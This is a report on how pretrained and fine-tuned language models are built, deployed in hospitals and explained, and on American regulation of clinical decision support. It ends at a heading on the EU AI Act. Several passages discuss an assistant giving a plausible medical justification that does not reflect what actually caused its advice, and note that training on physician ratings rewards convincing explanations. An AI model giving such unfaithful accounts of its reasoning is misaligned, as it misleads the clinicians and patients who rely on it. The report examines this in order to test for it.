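# Explaining pretrained and fine-tuned language models in healthcare

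## What are pretrained and fine-tuned language models, and how does medicine use them?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is. It can write a discharge letter or an answer to a medical question by picking a word and repeating the calculation. Developers build nearly all current models in two main steps. The first and much larger step, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text from a broad collection of sources such as web pages, books and articles. The second, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller set of examples to adapt the model to a task, a field or a style of answering.

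Hospitals, insurers and patients now use these models to summarise records, draft notes, search the literature and interpret test results. A model learns how to turn a patient's record into an answer during training, and what it learns is spread over billions of numbers rather than written down as rules. When an answer could change a treatment, people want to know why the model gave it. Several techniques offer explanations, but an explanation can sound right without describing how the model actually produced its answer.

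### From text to a prediction

Almost all of these models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training a network means adjusting these numbers.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long drug name such as "spironolactone" may take several. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and adds a second list that marks the token's place in the sequence, because the later steps would otherwise ignore word order. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the list at every position. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one position. The smaller version of BERT, a widely used early transformer, has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each activation, and 110 million parameters.

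Each layer does two things. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position on its own. Nerella, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Healthcare*, set out the attention step as follows. Stack the activations into a matrix X with one row per token. Multiply X by three different matrices of learned weights to get three new matrices: the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. Then compute

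softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each row of Q corresponds to a position that the layer is updating, and each row of K to a position it may draw on. The product QKᵀ (the small T means that K has its rows and columns swapped) gives one score for each pair of query and key. Dividing the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, keeps them in a range where training stays stable. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called attention weights. Multiplying the weights by V mixes the value rows in those proportions.

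In a made-up example with the tokens "potassium", "is" and "6.1", the raw scores at "6.1" are 4, 0 and 2, and d is 4. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Two thirds of what attention adds at "6.1" therefore comes from "potassium", which is one way the model's representation of a bare number could come to include the information that it is a blood result. Researchers disagree about whether weights like these explain a prediction.

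Real models run many such attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned matrices. The smaller version of BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so a single note produces 144 tables of attention weights. After the last layer, a model that generates text converts the activation at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a final softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

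### The stages of training

Pretraining needs no separate labels because the correct answers are already in the text. Developers of BERT-style models hide some of the tokens, usually 15%, and train the model to predict them from the words on both sides. Developers of GPT-style models train the model to predict the next token. To stop it from using the answer, they set the attention scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (Guruprakash and Krithika, 2026) traces the growth in model size from 340 million parameters in the larger BERT to 175 billion in GPT-3 and more than a trillion in some later systems.

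Some developers then continue pretraining the model on medical text, which may be journal abstracts, full research articles or hospital notes with names removed. The training task stays the same, but the new text is meant to help the model process medical language. Clinical notes, for example, are full of abbreviations and half-sentences that are rare on the open web.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples that pair an input with the output the developer wants. For a model that predicts readmission, the examples are old discharge notes, each labeled with whether the patient was readmitted. For an assistant, the examples are requests paired with good answers, and the training is called instruction tuning. Either people or a stronger model write these answers. Guruprakash and Krithika warn that a model trained on answers from a stronger model can inherit the stronger model's errors.

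Developers next train the model on feedback. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation achieves a similar result by training on the pairs directly, without a reward model. Feedback can also be automated. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and the criticisms become training data. For questions with one right answer, such as a dose calculation, a short program can check the answers.

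These later stages change behaviour a great deal for their size. Guruprakash and Krithika describe OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT work, in which annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, tuned on demonstrations and rankings, to those of the raw GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Physicians also provide such feedback. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 of them had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their comments had been used in training. A physician can judge whether the reason given in an answer is medically sound, but cannot see whether the model actually relied on it. Such ratings therefore push a model towards convincing explanations, which reflect the model's actual reasons only by chance.

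Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many teams use low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a fine-tuning method that developers can use in either of the last two stages. They freeze each original weight matrix W and train only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. A hospital could keep one base model and switch between a small adapter for radiology reports and another for discharge letters.

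### Classifiers and assistants

The term "medical language model" refers to two rather different kinds of model. The older kind is a classifier built on an encoder, a transformer in which each position can use information from the positions both before and after it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example. To use it for prediction, developers place a special marker at the start of the note, take the activation at that marker after the last layer, and feed it to a small added network that outputs a probability. They then fine-tune the entire model on labelled notes.

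In 2019, researchers at Korea University created BioBERT by continuing BERT's pretraining on biomedical abstracts and articles. Two groups released models named ClinicalBERT the same year, both trained on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and one of the models predicted readmission within 30 days. This kind of classifier outputs one number for one fixed question. Explaining its output means identifying which parts of the patient's note raised or lowered that number, and by how much.

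A generative assistant can take any question and writes its answer token by token. Google's Med-PaLM, announced in December 2022, is a 540-billion-parameter general model adapted to medical questions with a small set of examples from clinicians. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of much smaller models for medical text and images, with weights that anyone can download. Downloadable weights matter for research on explanation because outsiders can inspect a model's activations only if its weights are available.

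An assistant's output is harder to explain than a BERT classifier's. It may run to several hundred tokens, each with its own calculation, and Guruprakash and Krithika note that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Unlike the classifier, an assistant can also write a justification on request. This is convenient, but the justification is also generated text, so its origin would need explaining too.

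### Present use

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) gives the fullest public account of an assistant in routine hospital work. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels added Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to its patient record software and runs it on the hospital's own server. When a doctor asks a question, the system adds the patient's allergies, conditions and medications to the prompt, along with up to 20 documents from the record. It can also search medical literature. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, changes the model's input without changing its weights.

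The hospital began with a one-month pilot among 28 senior physicians from nine specialties. Eighteen of them used the assistant daily, and five stopped after a first look. The hospital then opened the system to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it between 8 May and 13 October 2025. Users looked for a specific piece of information in 36.8% of these conversations, summarised in 26.5%, wrote notes in 20.7% and sought clinical decision support, the category closest to medical advice, in 11.0%. These shares are approximate because Qwen3 itself sorted the conversations, and in the pilot its sorting was based on only the first message and the title. According to *Maxime Griot*, an undated Stanford University profile of the lead developer, the assistant is called Chopper and has more than 2,000 users.

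These figures show that clinicians will use such a tool, but they give little evidence of how often it is right. Griot and colleagues collected no patient outcomes, and users rated fewer than 1% of the answers after the pilot, with 90 positive ratings and 100 negative. The individual comments are more informative. One physician reported that the assistant had suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered. Another agreed with its conclusion that a patient needed anticoagulation but found that it had got several components of the bleeding-risk score wrong.

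Under the heading of "explainability", the hospital's system links each answer to the documents it consulted. This is useful because a doctor can open a linked document and check a fact. But the links show only which documents went into the prompt, not which of them affected the answer.

The large American developers entered healthcare in January 2026. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare on 8 January, with Cedars-Sinai and Boston Children's Hospital among the first customers. In September, it announced a link to records held in Epic, the software the Brussels hospital also uses (OpenAI, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*, 2026). Physicians gave 4,363 ratings to answers based on connected records and judged 99.1% of them safe. On 16 November, the company added agents that operate record software by clicking and typing. Pennic (2026), in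 *HLTH26*, describes a test task in which the agent read a child's fracture notes and weight records and drafted ibuprofen instructions for the family, which a clinician had to approve before they were sent. Reviewers rated 99% of the agent's actions safe across 325 such tasks. In July, OpenAI opened a separate consumer service to American adults. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

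Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare on 11 January (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*). It connects Claude models to Medicare coverage rules, diagnosis codes and the PubMed literature database, largely for paperwork such as insurers' approval of treatments. Anthropic still offers it on its current product page, *Transform healthcare from insight to action*. *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) reports that Syed Mohiuddin, the company's head of healthcare, told a conference in November that models can take on administrative work now, but that acting independently for a patient requires better information, validation and safety testing.

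These products may involve less medical fine-tuning than their names suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26* mentions models trained specifically for healthcare tasks, but it also quotes Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, saying of the launch that "these are not new models". The Brussels team lists fine-tuning its own models among its next steps. OpenAI does train on physicians' feedback, but the models it trains this way are its general GPT models. A typical medical assistant in late 2026 is thus a general model, fine-tuned mainly to be a good assistant, with a patient's record in its prompt. An explanation of its answer has to cover the record, the retrieval and the model.

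### Faithful and plausible explanations

In this report, an explanation is any account of why a model gave a particular output, whether it comes from a mathematical method, an added tool or the model's own text. Interpretability is a narrower term for how well a person can work out from the model's actual calculation how it produces its outputs.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. Neither property guarantees the other. A list of 4,000 activations may be faithful without convincing readers, and doctors may find a fluent paragraph of textbook medicine convincing even though it is unrelated to the calculation that produced the advice.

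An invented case illustrates the difference. A 74-year-old woman with heart failure and weak kidneys takes spironolactone, a drug that helps the heart but makes the kidneys retain potassium. This morning her potassium is 6.1 mmol/L. The usual upper limit is around 5, and a level above 6 can disturb the heart's rhythm. The hospital's assistant, with her record in its prompt, advises stopping spironolactone. Its stated reason is that her potassium is high and the drug raises it.

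The advice and the pharmacology are sound, and any doctor would find the explanation plausible. But suppose her record also contains an old line from a pharmacist, "suggest stopping spironolactone", copied forward from a previous admission. The model may have produced its advice from that line alone. In that case, the explanation is correct about the patient but doesn't describe how the model produced its advice.

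Rereading the explanation will not settle the matter, but an experiment might. Someone could delete the pharmacist's line and run the model again, a test called ablation, or keep the line and change the potassium from 6.1 to 4.2. If the model still advises stopping the drug when the potassium is normal, the high value was not necessary for that advice. This patient should stop the drug either way, but a later patient with a normal potassium and the same outdated line in the record could lose a drug that is helping.

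## What do clinicians and patients need an explanation for?

The doctor who reads the advice to stop spironolactone has a few minutes to decide whether to follow it. The patient will want to know why she has to stop taking a tablet that was helping. If something goes wrong, an investigator may review the advice a year later. All three might ask for an explanation, but they would use it differently, and the use determines whether it has to be faithful.

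### The jobs an explanation does

A doctor deciding whether to follow the model's advice needs the facts about this patient that support it. The doctor can check these in seconds, because the potassium is in the laboratory results and the drug is on the medication list. A sound medical argument can be enough for this decision even if the model reached its advice in a different way, because the doctor can judge the argument on its merits.

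An explanation may need to be faithful to expose an error, depending on the error. If the assistant had misread a potassium of 4.1 as 6.1, even an unfaithful explanation that quoted the number would expose the mistake. But if the assistant had relied on the pharmacist's outdated line, an explanation that mentioned only potassium would hide the mistake.

Patients mostly want an explanation of their illness, not of the software. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, a study of how patients judge consultations, divides a diagnostic explanation into four parts: the symptoms needed to confirm the condition, the reasons for choosing this diagnosis over others, the treatment options with a recommendation, and the effects of the suggested medicine. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that patients need to know how certain a result is, and which part is the algorithm's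 estimate and which is the clinician's recommendation.

Ethicists disagree about whether patients are also owed an explanation of the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments. One is that informed consent requires patients to understand a treatment's risks and benefits, but has never required them to understand its mechanism. A reply is that patients who learn how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis keep some dignity and may be less likely to deny the diagnosis. This is a good reason to explain the diagnosis, but a weaker reason to explain the model's calculation.

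Doctors also have to record why they followed or overrode advice. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) describes physicians as a buffer between patients and harmful AI output, and as both being and feeling legally responsible for what happens. The viewpoint article *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) lists clinicians' inability to justify following or overriding advice among the risks of current tools. A doctor who keeps the patient on spironolactone might write that blood cells had burst in the sample tube, which releases potassium and gives a falsely high reading, and that a repeat test is under way. That note records the doctor's reason, but the hospital also has to store what the assistant displayed, because a later run may produce something else.

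To contest a model's decision, patients and clinicians need to know the actual reason for it and what evidence would reverse it. For example, if an insurer's model refuses to pay for a drug that would lower a patient's potassium, a plausible but false explanation would lead her and her doctor to appeal on the wrong grounds. European law gives patients some basis for requesting an explanation, but *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that the law does not specify what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

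An investigation after harm can take weeks, so the explanation can be long and technical. Investigators need the exact prompt, the retrieved documents and the version of the model so they can repeat the run and remove parts of the input. Yang and colleagues warn that harm can arise between developers, the firms that install a system, hospitals and clinicians, with nobody clearly responsible. In the spironolactone case, investigators would want to know whether to blame the copied-forward note, the software that put it into the prompt, or the weight the model gave the note.

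### What users ask for

Clinicians and developers tend to focus on different information about clinical AI. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about what information people need about clinical decision support. Clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting. They largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an error. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but they suggest that publishing more technical detail may not give most clinicians the information they want.

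The need for an explanation also depends on the decision. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* draws on interviews with 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care. A nurse thought that a bed-allocation suggestion needs less explanation than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which other lung conditions can resemble. Another said that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. Four interviewees valued explanations that could reinforce or challenge their own view, and a senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". That is a sensible way to treat a colleague's argument, but it means that a language model's well-written justification can change a decision whether or not the justification is faithful.

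Surveys find strong demand for explanations but differ on how much explanations matter for trust. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a written report combined with a box around the suspicious area. Half of them trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested.

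Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Respondents ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as grounds for trust, but they consistently asked for explanations. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, got a rather different result when 275 Spanish healthcare professionals rated 16 scenarios that varied in eight respects. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on the ratings, close to that of a familiar interface (0.71) and agreement within the team (0.64), while the system's stated accuracy had an effect of only 0.10.

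Differences in method may partly explain this. People who rank factors in the abstract can give the answer they consider responsible, whereas their ratings of scenarios reflect what sways them. Validation in a clinic also involves more than a stated accuracy figure, and the size of an effect depends on how widely the scenarios vary each factor. Even so, the Spanish result is a warning to buyers of these systems that an explanation may raise trust more than evidence that the system works does.

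The form of an explanation matters too. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested three formats on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. One group saw only the system's recommendation, another also saw SHAP values, a common kind of input score, and a third saw the scores with a written clinical interpretation. The groups rated whether they would like to use the system frequently, averaging 2.97, 3.63 and 4.08 out of 5, respectively. The written interpretation made the system more attractive, but these ratings don't measure whether the interpretation was faithful.

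Much of the field has the same gap. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases and screened more than 8,000 papers. Of the 274 on healthcare applications, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation itself. The reviewers excluded these, 19 more in which a person or a script stood in for the AI, and others for different reasons, which left 82 studies. They note that most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could score well on all three, at least while the model's advice is mostly right.

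Some proposed tests of faithfulness have the same weakness. *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) suggests checking whether a model's explanation for recommending a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. This is useful for judging whether the explanation is medically sound, but it cannot show whether the model relied on the reason it gave.

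### "Why this drug?" and "What would change the advice?"

People who ask why often have an alternative in mind. *MetaExplainer* (2025), a framework for generating several types of explanation, describes a contrastive explanation as one that answers "why this output instead of that output". Suppose the patient also takes ramipril, another heart drug that can raise potassium, and the doctor asks why the assistant would stop spironolactone and not ramipril. "Her potassium is high" no longer answers the question, because high potassium is a reason to stop either drug. The answer has to name a difference between them, which might be that her spironolactone dose doubled last week, while her ramipril dose has been the same for years.

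Another difference is that the pharmacist's line names only spironolactone, and the model may have relied on that. If the doctor asks the assistant why, it may well give the medical answer whether or not the model relied on the line. It would be more informative to replace "spironolactone" with "ramipril" in the pharmacist's line and run the model again. If the advice switches to stopping ramipril, the line determined the choice of drug.

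A counterfactual explanation describes how changing part of the input would have changed the output. *Imaginative Thought* gives the example of a bank customer who learns that the system would have approved their loan if they had asked for $2,000 less. Formally, for a model f and a record x, a counterfactual is a record x′, as close to x as possible, for which f(x′) differs from f(x). Several hundred algorithms now search for such records.

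The loan example has one number to change and a yes-or-no answer. A language model's advice is harder to handle, because someone has to decide which differences in wording count as different advice. Answers also vary between runs, so a single run for each version of the record proves little. Imagine 20 runs of each version of the spironolactone record, with these made-up results:

| | Pharmacist's line kept | Pharmacist's line deleted |
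|---|---|---|
| Potassium 6.1 | 19 of 20 advise stopping | 18 of 20 |
| Potassium 4.2 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Either the high potassium or the old line is enough to produce the advice, so changing just one of them makes little difference. A search limited to single changes would find no counterfactual and might wrongly suggest that neither item mattered. In fact, the assistant would usually have given different advice if the potassium had been normal and the old line absent.

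Clinicians may expect a counterfactual to describe good care rather than what a system would do, as in the loan example. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* describes an interface for perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery. Its counterfactual text explained how the case would have to change for the alternative action to be appropriate. For the spironolactone patient, continuing the drug might be appropriate at a potassium of 4.2, but the assistant would still usually advise stopping it. If the assistant writes "with a normal potassium, she could continue", the statement is medically correct but may give a false impression of the assistant's own behaviour.

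Explanations can create similar confusion about causes. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a hypothetical system that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. This explanation shows only that the low reading raised the model's estimate of risk. A clinician may conclude that sepsis made the pressure fall, when it may be low for another reason.

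Studies of preferences do not show that one type of explanation is clearly preferred. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news article of 24 November, describes a clinical-scenario study in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than the physicians were, possibly because patients can learn from a counterfactual what they might do about a result. However, people imagining an illness may not want the same things as people who are ill.

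*From Facts to Foils* (2025) offers some indirect support from outside medicine. Its participants judged explanations of automated rooms, such as why a door was locked, and preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted control. In medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 118 participants in which counterfactual images earned more trust and satisfaction than two kinds of heat map. Yet *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, which used a model of patients' risk of deterioration, found that clinicians understood input scores, counterfactuals and rules, and that all three increased their trust. It also cites earlier work in which input scores had more effect than counterfactuals.

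### Six requirements, and where they conflict

The jobs and the user studies point to six requirements for an explanation.

| Requirement | In the spironolactone case | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | Mentions the pharmacist's line if it affected the advice | Investigators, doctors looking for errors, anyone contesting a decision |
| Specific to the patient | Cites her potassium, kidney function and current dose | The treating doctor and the patient |
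| Checkable in the time available | Links to the blood result and the medication entry | The treating doctor |
| Stable under rewording | Gives the same reasons for "should she stop it?" and "can she stay on it?" | The treating doctor, and regulators who test the system |
| Open about uncertainty | Mentions that a damaged sample could explain the reading | The patient and the treating doctor |
| Usable for contesting a decision | States what new evidence would reverse the advice | The patient, and a doctor who disagrees |

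Faithfulness conflicts with quick checking, because a full account of what influenced the advice may be far too long to read on a ward round. Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero (2026), in *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making*, recommend a structured explanation that takes little effort to read, with interactive detail for those who want it. This helps, but someone still has to choose what goes on the first screen. If the pharmacist's line appears only in the interactive detail, a busy doctor will probably miss it.

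Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. If the model relies on the potassium under one wording of the doctor's question and on the old note under another, a faithful explanation has to change too. A developer could make the explanations uniform with a fixed template, but that would hide a fault in the advice. Doctors are better off seeing the reasons change, because the change is a reason to be careful with the recommendation.

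It is hard to give patients an explanation that is both clear and open about uncertainty. Fluent explanations can persuade lay people even when the AI is wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. "Your potassium is too high, so you need to stop this tablet" is easy to follow. Adding that the sample may have been damaged makes the message less clear but gives the patient a reason to ask for a repeat test before she stops the tablet.

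## What explanations do laws and regulators require?

In the United States, a developer can keep medical software out of device regulation partly by letting healthcare professionals review the basis of its advice. The European Union requires regulated systems to be transparent and gives patients limited rights to an explanation. Congress and the EU wrote the oldest of these rules in 2016, a year before the first transformer, and it is often unclear how the rules apply to language models.

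### The American exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and the legal definition of a device can include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of that definition. The agency's guidance on the exemption, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four criteria, and software has to meet all of them:

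1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
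4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Only the last of these, the independent-review criterion, is about explanation. A developer can still sell software that fails it, but the software is then a medical device, and FDA may have to review it before sale. FDA had authorised 1,016 devices that use AI by October 2024, most of them for radiology (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A decade of review in global regulation and research*). Software that analyses radiology images is a device however well its developer explains it. Device review mainly assesses whether a product is safe and works, and a model can pass even if nobody can follow its calculation. The evidence may still be thin. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026)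 reports that fewer than 2% of cleared devices are supported by randomised trials.

The assistant that advised stopping spironolactone would easily meet the criteria about data. In FDA's example, software that works out a potassium level from the reaction in a laboratory analyser is a device, but a level of 4.0 mmol/L already in the patient's record is medical information.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

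FDA published new guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace its 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January to remove a stray reference to urgent decisions. The guidance explains how FDA interprets the statute and when it intends to enforce it, but does not bind developers.

The most important change for language models concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, developers had to offer a list of options even if only one made clinical sense. The FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

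Lawyers disagree about whether software that gives a single recommendation can now qualify for the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats it as eligible. The law firm Covington argues that FDA has not changed its reading of the statute and is only declining to enforce it. The wording of the guidance supports Covington, so developers of such software depend on a policy that FDA could reverse without any change in the law.

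Covington also notes that FDA does not explain how to decide when only one option is clinically appropriate. Stopping spironolactone may well be the only appropriate choice for a patient with a potassium of 6.1, but at 5.6 a doctor might halve the dose instead. Whether the same assistant falls within FDA's policy could therefore depend on the patient.

The FDA also relaxed its position on some risk scores. It does not intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate versions that predict an event in the next 24 hours or add genetic data with no established relevance.

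The agency also moved its discussion of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong, to the independent-review criterion. FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision has too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software for urgent decisions therefore remains a device, as it was under the 2022 guidance. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. It also objects that FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 aerospace paper, although researchers have since studied the bias in clinicians.

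Software that analyses images is still a medical device, and so is software that advises patients or carers, although FDA does not enforce the requirements for some low-risk products. Covington points out that the agency announced no new policy for consumer health chatbots.

Whether the spironolactone assistant counts as a device could depend on urgency, because a potassium of 6.1 can be dangerous. One of FDA's examples of a device is a tool that recommends an antidote based on the level of digoxin, another heart drug, in a patient's blood. FDA counts it as a device partly because that decision is urgent. The assistant is more likely to qualify for the exemption if it is used for medication reviews at routine appointments than if it is used in an emergency department.

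### What is the "basis" of a language model's advice?

FDA recommends several disclosures to satisfy the independent-review criterion. Developers should state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. They should identify the input data, with instructions on how to obtain it and what quality it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including:

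- the general approach, such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel or machine learning, with the logic or methods where appropriate
- the data, in enough detail for professionals to judge whether it represents their own patients
- the results of clinical validation, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable

For each patient, the software should display the relevant facts and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected data. The FDA wants the most useful information first, to avoid overloading the reader. Developers may take a different approach if it still allows independent review.

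FDA's examples clarify what it expects. One exempt tool lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates any missing data. FDA treats a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclosed its purpose and intended users. Professionals could not tell what information the tool used from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". FDA also treats a tool that ranks treatments for depression as a device because, although it discloses its inputs, it neither supplies the full reports of the studies it uses nor identifies those that best match the patient.

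The basis of the kidney tool's advice is easy to identify because the tool displays the guideline rule that produced it. With a language model, the reasons that support the advice can differ from what produced it, so "basis" could mean either. The medical case for the advice here consists of the potassium result, the drug's known effect and a guideline. What caused the model to give the advice might include the pharmacist's outdated line.

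The guidance has support for both readings. FDA wants professionals to rely on their own judgment, and a doctor can judge the medical case for stopping spironolactone without knowing anything about the model. But "influenced" is a causal word, and FDA also considers it helpful for professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. FDA has not said which reading applies to language models. Covington calls the guidance silent on AI, and FDA's advice on this criterion includes little about AI beyond a mention of "AI/ML techniques" as one approach a developer might describe.

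If a sound medical case is enough, a language model could probably meet the criterion when its use is narrow and involves no urgent decisions. A developer might restrict an assistant to medication reviews under named guidelines, have it display the test results and guideline passages that support each recommendation, and publish a validation study. The developer of a general assistant would find this much harder, because they would have to describe the relevant data behind a model pretrained on a vast collection of text and validate answers to questions that nobody can list in advance. A doctor would not learn much about the basis of one sentence of advice from a list of source documents, such as the Brussels assistant provides.

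If the basis must be the actual cause, even the narrow assistant may fail, because its developer would need evidence that the model relied on the reasons it displayed.

The medical argument for a recommendation protects patients well when the doctor can check all of it and only one conclusion follows. It protects them less when several options are defensible, such as stopping either spironolactone or ramipril, because the assistant can give a respectable medical argument for whichever it recommends.

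### The end of the federal model card

A separate American rule applies to AI tools inside patient record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the certification programme for this software. In December 2023, it introduced the first federal transparency requirement for predictive algorithms in certified software. HHS (2023) estimated that certified software supported the care provided by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

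Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts, known as source attributes or a model card, about each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks and the plan for monitoring it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the requirement covers tools that developers supply as part of certified software. The requirement therefore does not cover every assistant that a hospital might add itself.

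A model card describes a model as a whole. It might state that the developer never tested the model on patients over 70, but it could not explain why the model advised a particular 74-year-old to stop a drug.

This requirement ends on 28 December 2026. ONC's proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropped the model cards from another. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule of 26 October removes only 14 criteria. The final rule still removes the model cards, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

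ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the cards' main readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians. Although a doctor treating patients has little use for a description of the training data, a committee needs one to decide whether to install the tool, and so does an investigator after a patient comes to harm.

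ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. This argument is less convincing, because FDA's device review excludes decision support that meets the exemption. Many tools in patient record software meet it, and Nonalgorithmic concludes that the non-discrimination rule will be the only federal minimum for them. FDA's recommended disclosures overlap with the 31 source attributes, but developers mostly decide for themselves whether their software meets the exemption. Hospitals that want the information can still require it in their purchase contracts.

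Nonalgorithmic contrasts this change with oversight of WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the approval rate to 84%, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned about problems in the pilot from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. A patient deciding whether to contest a refusal could learn a lot from how often clinicians reverse the AI's decisions, even without an explanation of how the model works.

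### Transparency and oversight in the EU's AI Act

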